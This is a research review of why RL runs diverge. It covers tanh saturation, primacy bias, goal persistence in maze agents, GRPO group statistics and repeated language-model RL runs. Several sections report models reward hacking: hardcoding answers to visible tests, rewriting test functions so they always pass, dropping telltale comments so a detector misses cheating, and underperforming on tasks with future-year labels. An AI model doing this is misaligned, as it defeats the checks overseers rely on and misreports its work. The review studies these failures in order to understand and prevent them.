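An agent with a random policy has to find rewards by chance before it can learn from them, so its initial weights and first experiences could affect how well it ends up performing. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested this on agents that control simulated bodies from camera images. They trained ten pairs of agents on each of five tasks with especially high variance. The two agents in a pair had the same initial weights and the same first batch of random experience, but all later randomness was independent. The correlation between their scores was close to zero, so the shared start didn't determine the result, though ten pairs per task could be too few to detect a modest influence.

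On some tasks, much of the variance came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered. In 40 runs of a walking task, several agents had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of these still had not after 1,000. The other runs differed relatively little.

Bjorck and colleagues traced these failures to the way the network produces its actions. It passes each output x through the function tanh(x), which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of this function is

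1 − tanh²(x),

which is 0.02 when the action is 0.99 and only 0.002 when it is 0.999. An agent whose outputs have grown too large takes nearly maximal actions and gets almost no gradient to correct them. All the runs seemed to start in this condition, and most escaped.

Keeping the outputs in a moderate range, along with a few other changes, cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three and raised the average reward. Because the agents still learned from data they had collected themselves, this is good evidence that much of the variance on these tasks came from a fault in the network rather than from the feedback loop. Vanishing gradients also explained the failed BERT runs.

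Value estimates that feed on themselves are another source of trouble. Many RL algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in situation s, by moving it towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The target contains the network's own estimate. Suppose every step earns 0.1 and γ is 0.99, so the true value is 10. If the network wrongly estimates 50 everywhere, the target is 0.1 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.6. The error shrinks by only 1 percent per round, and it takes about 69 rounds to halve. In a neural network it can also grow, because raising the estimate for one situation tends to raise it for similar ones, including those that supply the targets.

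### Overtraining on the first data

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) describe two such failures. In one, an agent had reached its goal in about 2 percent of its stored attempts, but its value network had collapsed and could not learn from them. In the other, value estimates became far too high and did not return to normal even after hundreds of thousands of updates. Nikishin and colleagues regard both as part of a broader problem, the primacy bias, in which an agent overfits its early experience and then learns poorly from later experience.

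In their most extreme test, Nikishin and colleagues used a simulated four-legged runner. The agent collected 100 data points, trained on them for 100,000 updates, and then returned to the normal schedule of one update per step. After almost a million more steps, it had still not recovered. Nobody would train an agent this way in practice, but milder versions of the problem appeared with only nine updates per step.

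Nikishin and colleagues then tested whether the agent was failing because of its data. They took all the data collected by an agent with nine updates per step and gave it to a new agent with the same settings but fresh random weights. The new agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data had been good enough and the old network had lost the ability to use it. They argue that a poor agent may still slow its own recovery by collecting worse data, but poor data can't be the main reason for this failure.

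Their remedy, based on the same result, was to periodically replace the last layers of the network with fresh random weights while keeping the stored experience. For agents with small networks, they reset the whole network.

| Algorithm and tasks | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated bodies | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated bodies from images | 569 | 762 |

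The scores are averages over the middle half of results. Performance dropped after each reset but often recovered within a few thousand steps, and on tasks where the agent had been stuck, it then rose above its old level. Resets also often reduced the variance between runs. They helped most when agents trained many times on each piece of data, and they more than doubled SAC's score at 32 updates per step. Resets helped even when the new weights came from the original seed, which agrees with the finding of Bjorck and colleagues that unlucky initial weights are not the cause.

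Researchers have since looked for more specific causes than early overfitting. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of how networks lose the ability to learn, lists units that stop responding, weights that grow too large, and internal features that collapse into a few dimensions. Any of these could make early training affect a network long after it has stopped needing what it learned then.

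### Agents trained on one goal and then another

The experiments so far mostly measure how well an agent performs. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained agents on known sequences of goals and tested what the agents pursued afterwards, which is closer to the concern in alignment. They used small mazes that contain an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other step.

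Brown and Young trained 12 agents with PPO, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on eight possible second goals, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in all. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then put every agent into mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 24 kinds of object, some in a colour or shape absent from training, made 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes per pair.

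Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

Preferences from the first stage survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. The mazes in its second stage contained no object except a red cross, so its preference for blue objects and diamonds never reduced its reward, and training did not discourage it.

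Old preferences could also prevent new ones from forming. An agent that had learned to pursue a red diamond and then trained on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent could already find the new goal by its colour, so it had little need to learn the shape. An SFT run that learns word matching first can get stuck for the same reason.

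Brown and Young built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. A simplified version shows why the order of training can matter. Each colour and shape has a value that starts at 0, and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values. Training on a goal raises its colour and shape values equally until they sum to a target, here 2. If the goal's value before training is v, each rises by (2 − v)/2.

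| Order of goals | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After the first stage, both features of the first goal have a value of 1. The second goal is also red, so it starts with a value of 1, and its colour and shape rise by only 0.5 each. Given a diamond and a cross of the same colour, the agent prefers the shape it learned first, although its most recent training rewarded the other. If the goals share no feature, as with a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features end at 1 in either order. Brown and Young's agents followed this pattern. Reversing the order could significantly change their final preferences when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they didn't.

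In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 parameters to 298 agents, including 190 that trained with an extra object in some of their mazes. They compared the model with a version that uses only the last goal and another that ignores the order of the goals.

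| Model | Correct predictions of the preferred object | The same, ignoring episodes where the agent reached neither |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Order ignored | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Last goal only | 77.3% | 71.7% |

These percentages exclude near-ties and come from the agents used to fit the model. But the model's error was almost the same on training histories that Brown and Young held out. When they fitted it only to agents with a single goal, it also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents better than the alternatives did.

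An agent's earlier goal therefore mattered a lot, but the order of the two goals had little additional effect on average. That average may understate the effect of order, because only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis had goals that shared exactly one feature. For the rest, order should matter little or not at all.

The result also shows that training can depend strongly on its history and still be predictable. The model usually predicts which object an agent will prefer without any information about the seed. Chance can explain at most part of the remaining errors. Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence, so they couldn't measure run-to-run variance directly. They also changed the goal for an entire stage, a much larger intervention than a different first batch of experience. Their results support path dependence in the broad sense that early training has a lasting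 effect, but provide little evidence on whether ordinary randomness would produce the same differences.

### Which causes remain with a pretrained language model

The clearest difference between agents trained from scratch and pretrained language models is that the agents start from a random policy. A pretrained language model already writes sensible responses, so it can earn some reward on many tasks from the first update. On a task it almost never solves, the outcome of a run could still depend on luck in finding the first success.

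Most of the network faults should also be weaker in language models, which choose tokens with a softmax instead of passing a motor command through tanh. A softmax still passes little gradient when the model is nearly certain, but pretraining gives the model a much better starting point than random, extreme actions. GRPO doesn't need a learned value network, so it avoids training value estimates on their own predictions, though PPO normally still trains such a network. RL on language models usually discards each batch of responses after one or a few updates, which avoids the heavy reuse of early data that made the primacy bias worse.

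A pretrained start doesn't necessarily remove variance. When Bjorck and colleagues started new agents with the image-processing layers of a successful one, the average standard deviation across five tasks fell only from 181 to 174. These layers supplied useful features but no competent behaviour, whereas a language model starts with both. It is harder to infer whether long RL runs on language models suffer from plasticity loss, because none of these experiments started from a fully pretrained policy.

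A language model trained by reinforcement still influences its own training data, and it may also show the persistence that Brown and Young observed. Their agents kept old preferences, such as one for blue diamonds, because later training didn't contradict them, which can happen in any network. A language model's earlier training stages are pretraining and SFT, which give it far more habits that could persist.

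## Differences between repeated reinforcement learning runs on language models

Few groups have repeated reinforcement learning on a language model often enough to check whether starting from a pretrained model makes runs vary less than they do for agents trained from scratch. Existing repeat runs usually end with similar scores, but the model can reach those scores in different ways, for example by solving a programming problem in one run and cheating on its tests in another.

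### How much a score changes without any retraining

Developers often test reasoning models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with 30 questions a year. If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 percentage points. The difference between an unchanged model's scores on two such tests has a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points.

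That is the worst case for a model that averages 50 percent. If p_i is the chance of a correct answer to question i, the variance of the score over n questions is

Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) / n²,

and a question that the model always or never solves adds nothing. A model that always solves ten of the 30 questions, never solves another ten and has an even chance on the rest also averages 50 percent, but the standard deviation of its score is only 5.3 points.

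In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested released reasoning models. On small competition tests, changing only the sampling seed often gave a standard deviation of 5 points or more. When they tested published models under one common protocol, many of the gains that other groups had credited to RL were much smaller. They didn't retrain the models, so we can't tell from their results how much of the reported variation comes from testing and how much from training. But the results do show that testing each model once isn't enough to establish a difference of a few points.

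Testing each model 16 times and averaging the scores divides the testing noise by four. An experimenter can also subtract the variance due to noise from the total variance in scores. If the scores of ten separately trained models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and testing noise alone has a standard deviation of 9.1, the models' true scores have a standard deviation of only √(10² − 9.1²), or about 4 points.

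### Runs that agree on their scores

Liu, Sun and Tan (2026, *DAGent*) used GRPO or a variant of it to train Qwen3-8B as a research agent, which searches for documents and combines what it finds into an answer. They compared six agent designs, with three training seeds each. The last column of the table pools the six designs, which assumes that the true spread is about the same for all of them.

| Test | Questions | Standard deviation across seeds, by design | Pooled |
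|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 150 | 1.0 to 2.4 points | 1.7 |
| GAIA | 103 | 1.0 to 2.9 points | 2.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 100 | 1.0 to 3.0 points | 2.1 |

Three runs are again too few to estimate the spread for any one design precisely, so the pooled figures are more informative. For BrowseComp-Plus, the 95 percent interval for the pooled spread is about 1.2 to 2.8 points. RL with the full method raised the main agent's average scores by 6 to 10 points, so the seed affected scores much less than training did.

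A spread of 2 points amounts to two or three questions. If two runs are equally good and differ independently from question to question, a spread of this size implies that exactly one of them answers correctly on 8 or 9 percent of the questions. The BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned gave different labels to 6.9 percent of ordinary sentence pairs. The tasks are too different to rank RL and SFT by how much their runs vary, but these results don't suggest that RL makes ordinary test scores vary more than SFT does.

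Larger experiments also found regular scores. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs and described each run's pass rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Curves fitted to the early part of a run predicted the later part well, including in one run of 100,000 GPU-hours. The error in the fitted ceiling, estimated from repeated runs of the same recipe, was about 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

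Some choices of method changed the ceiling, while others, such as how the loss averages over responses, mainly changed how quickly a run approached it. This is evidence that pass rates on problems like those in training depend little on chance and on some details of procedure. That is expected, because RL directly optimises the pass rate, just as pretraining directly optimises the loss.

### Updates that depend on a few lucky responses

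GRPO learns about the task only from mixed groups, in which some responses succeed and others fail. If each of G independent responses succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

q(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

When answers are marked only right or wrong, GRPO learns from a group of sampled answers only if the group contains both kinds. For a group of eight, the chance of this is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8, where p is the chance that the model solves the problem on one attempt. This is 99 percent when the model solves the problem half of the time, 34 percent when it solves it one time in 20, and 8 percent when it solves it one time in 100. *AdaC-GRPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why RL stalls on hard problems. The formula also suggests that runs with different seeds should drift apart on hard problems, because chance determines which runs learn from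 them.

Suppose exactly one of eight responses succeeds. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives the success an advantage of √7 (about 2.6) and each failure about −0.4. The successful response gets all the positive credit, even if it reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that such an update may reinforce a success that the model can't reliably reproduce. In another run, the first success on the same problem may come from a different method.

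Li and colleagues trained a model to solve Sudoku puzzles from images. When training with DAPO, a GRPO variant, reached the hardest puzzles, all answers had the same accuracy in 99.7 percent of groups. Their own method, which picks difficulty levels at which the model succeeds 30 to 80 percent of the time, lowered this share to 54.7 percent. They aimed to speed up learning, but this kind of curriculum should also make repeated runs more alike, because each update then uses more successes.

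### A measured link between reasoning and action that changed sign

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write out its reasoning and then decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given moment in a group conversation. Each update used eight responses to each of 16 prompts. For about 15 of the 16 prompts, all eight responses received the same reward. Each update therefore depended on roughly one prompt, and a run of 150 updates depended on roughly 150 prompts.

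Training hardly changed the quality of the decisions. On a measure that weights speaking and silence equally and has a maximum of 1, the model scored 0.536 before RL. It scored 0.520 after a run that rewarded only correct decisions, and 0.549 after a run that added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning.

Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the reasoning affected the decision. They measured how often the decision changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway and when they replaced all of it with neutral filler of the same length. The original model changed its decision in 27.7 percent of cases after the cut and 40.3 percent with filler. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is the dependence gap. A positive gap means that the model keeps its original decision more often with half of its real reasoning than with filler.

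| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decisions, with the bonus for dependence | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

Test noise can't explain the variation between seeds in the first row. The gaps have a standard deviation of 0.09 across the three seeds, while the reported p-values imply an error of about 0.02 in each gap. A researcher who had run only the second seed would have found a statistically significant result and concluded that training for accuracy reverses the link between reasoning and action.

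The bonus seems to make the gap more consistent, but three runs per reward are too few to establish this. The two averages, 0.03 and 0.08, are only about one standard error apart. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers comparing rewards should treat the training run, rather than the test question, as the unit of evidence.

A run with a negative gap may still use its reasoning. Using probes, Mendi and Bent found that the original model's decision was barely readable from its activations until the last quarter of the reasoning. The first half may therefore contain arguments for either side, and a run that learned to raise the objections first could have a negative gap. Either way, the gap differed between runs, so the accuracy reward didn't determine it.

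Mendi and Bent later doubled the group size and sampled more randomly, which cut the share of uniform groups to about 3 in 16 but did not improve performance. It is an open question whether repeated runs with these settings would agree more closely on the dependence gap.

### Ten runs on a task that is easy to cheat

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, repeated RL more times than most studies. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on short programming problems. The prompt contained one test, and further tests were hidden. The model received 1 point for passing the visible test, minus a small penalty for long code. It could therefore get the reward by writing code that just printed the answer to that test, which is a form of reward hacking.

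Ten runs used this reward alone. In ten others, Jiang and colleagues subtracted 10ψ from it, where ψ is a probe's estimate, between 0 and 1, of whether the response is dishonest. The probe reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it answered truthfully. With this penalty, any response with ψ above 0.1 loses more reward than it can gain by passing the test.

After 120 updates, they tested each model on 60 new problems and sorted the runs into three end states. A run counted as collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5 percent of the problems. It counted as hacking if its pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 percentage points above its pass rate on all tests. They called the rest "alive and honest".

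| End state | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 2 |
| Collapsed | 2 | 1 |
| "Alive and honest" | 1 | 7 |

The outcomes varied less than the first column suggests. The one run classified as honest passed the visible test on five problems and all the tests on none, so it barely missed being classified as collapsed. The seven hacking runs were nearly identical, each passing the visible test on at least 90 percent of the problems and all the tests on exactly one. Without the penalty, no run learned the intended task, and the seed determined whether a run learned to cheat or learned nothing useful.

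With the penalty, the seven honest runs passed all the tests on 23 to 45 percent of the problems. One of the two hacking runs had a gap of 33 points, just over the cut-off, and the other had a gap of 85. The penalty clearly changed the odds of an honest run, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of those odds, since seven honest runs in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35 to 93 percent.

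A collapsed run may have trouble recovering because it has no successes to reinforce. The penalty for long code could make this worse. It would be the only source of differences in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation would scale those tiny differences up to full-size advantages, favoring shorter and shorter answers.

### What happens when the runs continue

Jiang and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen3-8B on competition programming problems, following ten pairs of runs for 360 updates. The two runs in each pair shared a seed but used different probes for the penalty. One probe used a question about honesty, as before. The other, called HACKTRACE, uses the activations the model computes while writing the code. This table gives the percentage of held-out attempts in which the model trained with the honesty question submitted no code.

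| Updates | Seed 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 55 | 100 | 63 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 7 | 63 | 17 | 75 |
| 240 | 98 | 100 | 87 | 83 | 97 | 82 | 47 | 93 | 45 | 13 |
| 360 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 20 | 100 |

By 360 updates, nine of the ten runs had almost stopped submitting code, so most of the differences that made them look highly path dependent after 120 updates were in how soon this happened. A run's results at a checkpoint were also a poor predictor of how it would end. Seed 12 had the fewest empty answers after 120 updates but only empty answers after 360, and seed 15 largely recovered before it collapsed for good.

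In most runs, the model eventually learned to write nothing, probably because of the reward rather than luck. Late in the first 120 updates, the penalty on honest solutions that passed the tests averaged 1.99 points, about twice the reward for passing, so writing nothing could score higher.

The HACKTRACE probe deducted only 0.05 points for such solutions, and after 360 updates, nine of its ten runs still honestly solved between 13 and 35 percent of the problems. The standard deviation across these nine runs was 7 percentage points, but test noise alone could produce up to 5.5, since each test had only 60 problems. In the tenth run, at least 87 percent of the answers were empty at each of the three checkpoints. Another run gave only empty answers after 120 updates but solved 17 percent of the problems after 240, so a collapse isn't always permanent.

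These results resemble those from SFT, where most runs of a recipe were close together and an occasional one failed. They differ in how much randomness each update involved. Jiang and colleagues used a single problem and eight attempts per update, far less than a large laboratory would use. Their prompt also told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary and explicitly allowed answers that recognise the example inputs, so the starting policy already leaned towards cheating.

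### Penalties that split the runs

Cheating rates varied most between seeds when the penalty was weak, and were similar across seeds when it was absent or strong. Without a penalty, 82 to 91 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats on average, depending on the settings. With a strong penalty, the HACKTRACE runs averaged 1 to 5 percent.

To study weak penalties, Jiang and colleagues added problems whose visible tests contained a wrong answer, so honest solutions would fail. With the honesty-question probe at a weight of 1 instead of 10, the cheating rate late in training averaged 50.9 percent across six runs, with a 95 percent interval of 17.5 to 83.8 percent, calculated by resampling whole runs. The runs had probably split into one group that nearly always cheated and another that hardly ever did, since the interval would be narrow if all six had cheated about half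 of the time. Three runs that always cheated and three that never did would give an interval of about 17 to 83 percent.

At a weight of 0.5, five runs with the same probe had an average cheating rate of 40.9 percent, with an interval of 1.3 to 80.4. Two runs that always cheated and three that never did would produce almost exactly these figures, and in that case the average would not describe any of the five models.

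Runs with a weak penalty don't always diverge, though. With the HACKTRACE probe, all six runs at a weight of 1 stopped cheating, while nearly all of the five runs at 0.5 cheated most of the time. Jiang and colleagues couldn't explain the result at 0.5, since the penalty from this probe reduced the reward for cheating more than the penalty from the other probe did.

The seeds also diverged when the model had to discover a way to avoid the penalty. One penalty used a detector that looks only at the words in the submitted code, where cheating solutions often had comments that gave them away. Some runs stopped writing the comments and went back to cheating, but training could not reinforce this in runs that never tried it. After 120 to 240 updates, 46 percent of the passing solutions in training were cheats, concentrated in a few seeds. On held-out problems, the cheating rate averaged 19.8 percent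 over seven runs, with an interval of 0.5 to 47.6 percent.

### A change of course that recurred in every run

Reward hacking doesn't always depend on the random seed. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed all the tests. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested this.

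Training went through three phases. During roughly the first ten updates, many responses replaced the tests with new ones that the model's own solution couldn't pass. This earned little reward, so the models then tried to solve the problems without changing the tests until about update 25. They seldom succeeded, and they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. This kind of hacking dominated the rest of training.

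Wu and Tang report that the pattern held in all five seeds for both models. Five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 48 percent for each model, but coincidence is less likely because both models followed the same course. The runs may still have changed phase at different updates.

Two further experiments suggest that the reward, rather than the seed, decided the outcome. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never entered the third phase, but Llama solved fewer of them and still entered it. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, testing limits from 50 down to 10. Both models went back to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

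The early behaviour didn't lock in because it received almost no reward. With every seed, the model was mostly honest at update 20, and a developer who judged the final model from that checkpoint would have been wrong. Runs can therefore agree closely with each other even when each reverses its behaviour partway through.

From the first update, these models tried to rewrite the tests in a large share of their responses, so every run had many chances to find a version that worked. The runs seem to have discovered cheating without comments less often. This difference fits the toy models from Geodesic, in which sampling luck matters less when a batch contains many examples of the decisive behaviour. It also fits evidence that RL tends to amplify output formats that pretraining has already made common, which would push runs from the same checkpoint in the same direction.

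### RL from human feedback

The experiments so far all used an automatic check of the result, sometimes with an added penalty from a probe. A complete rerun of RLHF has more sources of randomness, because a new seed can change the SFT model, the reward model and the RL run itself.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and several seeds. Each seed went through all three steps (SFT, reward modelling and RL), so comparing the final models can't show how much of their difference came from RL alone. The paper also lists more than 20 implementation details that matter for reproducing this work, which suggests that two loosely similar recipes could give different results. Few experiments hold the SFT and reward models fixed, change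 only the RL seed and then compare behaviour.

In theory, the reward model could matter more than the RL seed, because the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β depends on the reward model but not on the seed. If a second reward model differs from the first by δ in how much it prefers response A to response B, the odds of A against B at the optimum change by a factor of

exp(δ/β).

With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.05, that factor is about 55. A modest disagreement between two reward models can therefore produce a large difference between the policies trained on them, even if each policy reaches its optimum exactly. Reward models that differ only in their pretraining seed can disagree in this way.

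The probes in HACKTRACE offer an indirect comparison, since they are also learned parts of a reward. Jiang and colleagues fitted the honesty-question probe twice, the second time with more complete labels for cheating attempts. Late in training, the models honestly solved an average of 6.2 percent of problems with the first version and 26.2 percent with the second. Most runs with the first version stopped working, and the change in the probe's training data prevented this in most runs with the second.

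### The missing repeats at frontier scale

No laboratory appears to have published several RL runs of a frontier model that started from the same checkpoint and differed only in random seed. The repeated runs that examined behaviour used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the longest lasted 360 updates. Khatri and colleagues used far more compute, but measured pass rates rather than behaviour.

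The larger batches used in frontier training should make common behaviors more consistent between runs. They should do this much less for a trick that appears once in a million responses, since it may turn up early in one run and never in another. Frontier models also work on long tasks with many steps, which give them more opportunities to find such tricks. Unless a laboratory repeats the training run, it can't tell whether a bad behavior in its newest model is one the recipe produces nearly every time or only in one run out of ten.

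## How the model entering reinforcement learning shapes what it learns

Repeated RL runs from one checkpoint can't show how much the checkpoint affects the result, because every run starts from it. Ten runs might end with the same behaviour only because the starting model already favoured it, and ten runs from another checkpoint might agree just as closely on a different behaviour. Results would then barely vary between runs from the same checkpoint but still depend heavily on pretraining and SFT.

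This is quite likely, because RL directly reinforces only the responses a model samples. Suppose a run samples 500,000 responses, and a behaviour keeps its starting probability until it first appears.

| Starting probability of the behaviour | Expected appearances in the run | Share of seeds in which it ever appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | Practically all |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1 | 63% |
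| 1 in 50 million | 0.01 | 1% |

Runs with different seeds differ much only in the middle row. But an SFT dataset that raises the behaviour's probability from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 1,000 gives nearly every run a chance to reinforce it. The calculation leaves out that learning one behaviour can make another more likely, which matters for strategies that are new to the model.

### Pretraining formats that compete during RL

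Tracing a habit back to pretraining requires knowing the pretraining data, which developers seldom publish. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open mathematical text. They mixed in up to three sets of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM are short Python functions, those in OpenMathInstruct1 put code between special tags, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are written in ordinary language.

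They then ran RL on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reward didn't depend on format, but RL pushed the models towards a single format with every pretraining mixture, typically within the first pass over the questions. Accuracy rose fastest during the same period.

| Model | Solved problems in pretraining | Before RL | Format that won |
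|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | All three sets | A mix of formats | TinyGSM |
| 150M | TinyGSM and 4 copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 28% TinyGSM, 62% OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 150M | TinyGSM and 8 copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1B | All three sets | Ordinary language least common, TinyGSM more accurate | Ordinary language |
| 1B | TinyGSM and 4 copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | A mix of formats | OpenMathInstruct1 |

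The winning format was usually the one in which the pretrained model was most accurate, but neither initial accuracy nor initial frequency always predicted the winner. With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the less accurate format won and overall accuracy fell. This was probably not due to chance in a single run, because GRPO and PPO led to the same winning format for each of the 150M models with four and eight copies.

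In the simple softmax model of lock-in, the more accurate format would eventually become dominant because each format's average reward is fixed. But a language model improves within a format as it trains, so a format that starts out worse can become the better one. This may have happened in the 1B model that switched to ordinary language and ended up more accurate than the 150M model with the same pretraining data. Such improvement doesn't explain the run in which accuracy fell, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure mode of RL.

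The early part of a run could also be misleading. During GRPO training, the 150M model pretrained on all three datasets at first seemed about to answer mostly in ordinary language. It then switched to the TinyGSM format. Its accuracy dropped sharply and recovered only once the model had settled on that format.

RL even settled choices that didn't affect correctness. A 150M model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first used a mixture of quotation marks around the comment at the top of its code, but came to use one kind consistently during RL. This could be because RL amplifies whichever equally rewarded option is already more common, or because the model drifted more generally towards the most typical TinyGSM style.

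With PPO, a stronger KL penalty preserved some of the variety. Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 left a minority of answers in ordinary language at about the same accuracy, roughly as one would expect if the optimum depends on the reference policy. The higher coefficient had no such effect with GRPO, where the software applied the penalty differently. Variety also survived better in expert iteration, which collects a model's correct answers and fine-tunes on them. Each round restarted from the original pretrained model, and the preference for one format grew only slightly, though accuracy ended lower than with PPO.

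Differences in ability from pretraining also persisted after RL. Zhao and colleagues tested five 1B models on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, before and after RL on the grade-school questions. Scores ranged from 4.8 to 34.6 percent before RL and from 9.6 to 44.4 percent after. RL added between 4 and 10 points and widened the gap between the best and worst models from 30 points to 35.

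### A mixture built to generalise badly

Barzdukas and colleagues built a starting model that makes the effect of earlier training much easier to see. They wrote 1,500 example responses to multiple-choice science questions, each starting with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Half the responses were written as an imaginary character, Alice, who answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. The other half were written as Bob, who does the reverse. After SFT on these examples, Gemma 3 1B Instruct answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

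RL then used only questions with label A and rewarded correct answers. It did not reward either name. Since Bob refuses every question with that label, his responses earned nothing, and the model soon answered as Alice practically every time. These are average results over five seeds:

| | Before RL | After RL on label A |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under label A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy under label B | 0.40 | 0 |

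The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed under label B. RL on label A had made it act more consistently as Alice, and SFT had taught it that Alice refuses under label B. RL on label B instead produced a model that answered as Bob and refused under label A. The reward required neither refusal, and a starting model without these two characters would have had no such pattern for RL to amplify.

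Accuracy under label A did not double, even though the share of Alice responses did. Barzdukas and colleagues say this is because they measured accuracy by always taking the model's most likely output, which exaggerates small imbalances in an even mixture. When they sampled normally in preliminary runs, accuracy rose from about 0.30 to 0.60.

They deliberately made the construction artificial, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like it. Real pretraining doesn't sort behaviour into two named characters with an explicit cue for each. But the same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in a version that distinguished the two policies by whether they reasoned in English or Chinese rather than by name.

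In another version, the labels were years. RL on tasks marked 2025 improved performance on those tasks, but the model still underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further RL on the 2026 tasks fixed the problem only for 2026. A developer who trained the model on each year's tasks as that year arrived would therefore see success every year, but the model would still be set to underperform on the next year's tasks.

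### Reward hacking seeded by a few examples

SFT can also unintentionally teach a model a bad habit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test. It can pass the test by solving the puzzle, but also by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The training reward depends only on whether the test passes, while the experimenters separately check whether the model solved the original puzzle.

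Of about 16,000 solutions collected from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the 15,599 that passed were kept. Filtering by outcome is common, but it also keeps cheats that succeed. About 1.2 percent of the remaining examples, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

When Khalifa and colleagues applied RL directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat. For the models that hadn't learned to cheat, they then added SFT on the o4-mini examples before RL. These models still almost never cheated at the start of RL, but several began to within 100 updates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent during training, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

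A model that copied the rate in its SFT data exactly would cheat about once in 83 responses, or three or four times in 300. That is enough for RL to reinforce cheating, because a cheat succeeds even on puzzles the model can't solve.

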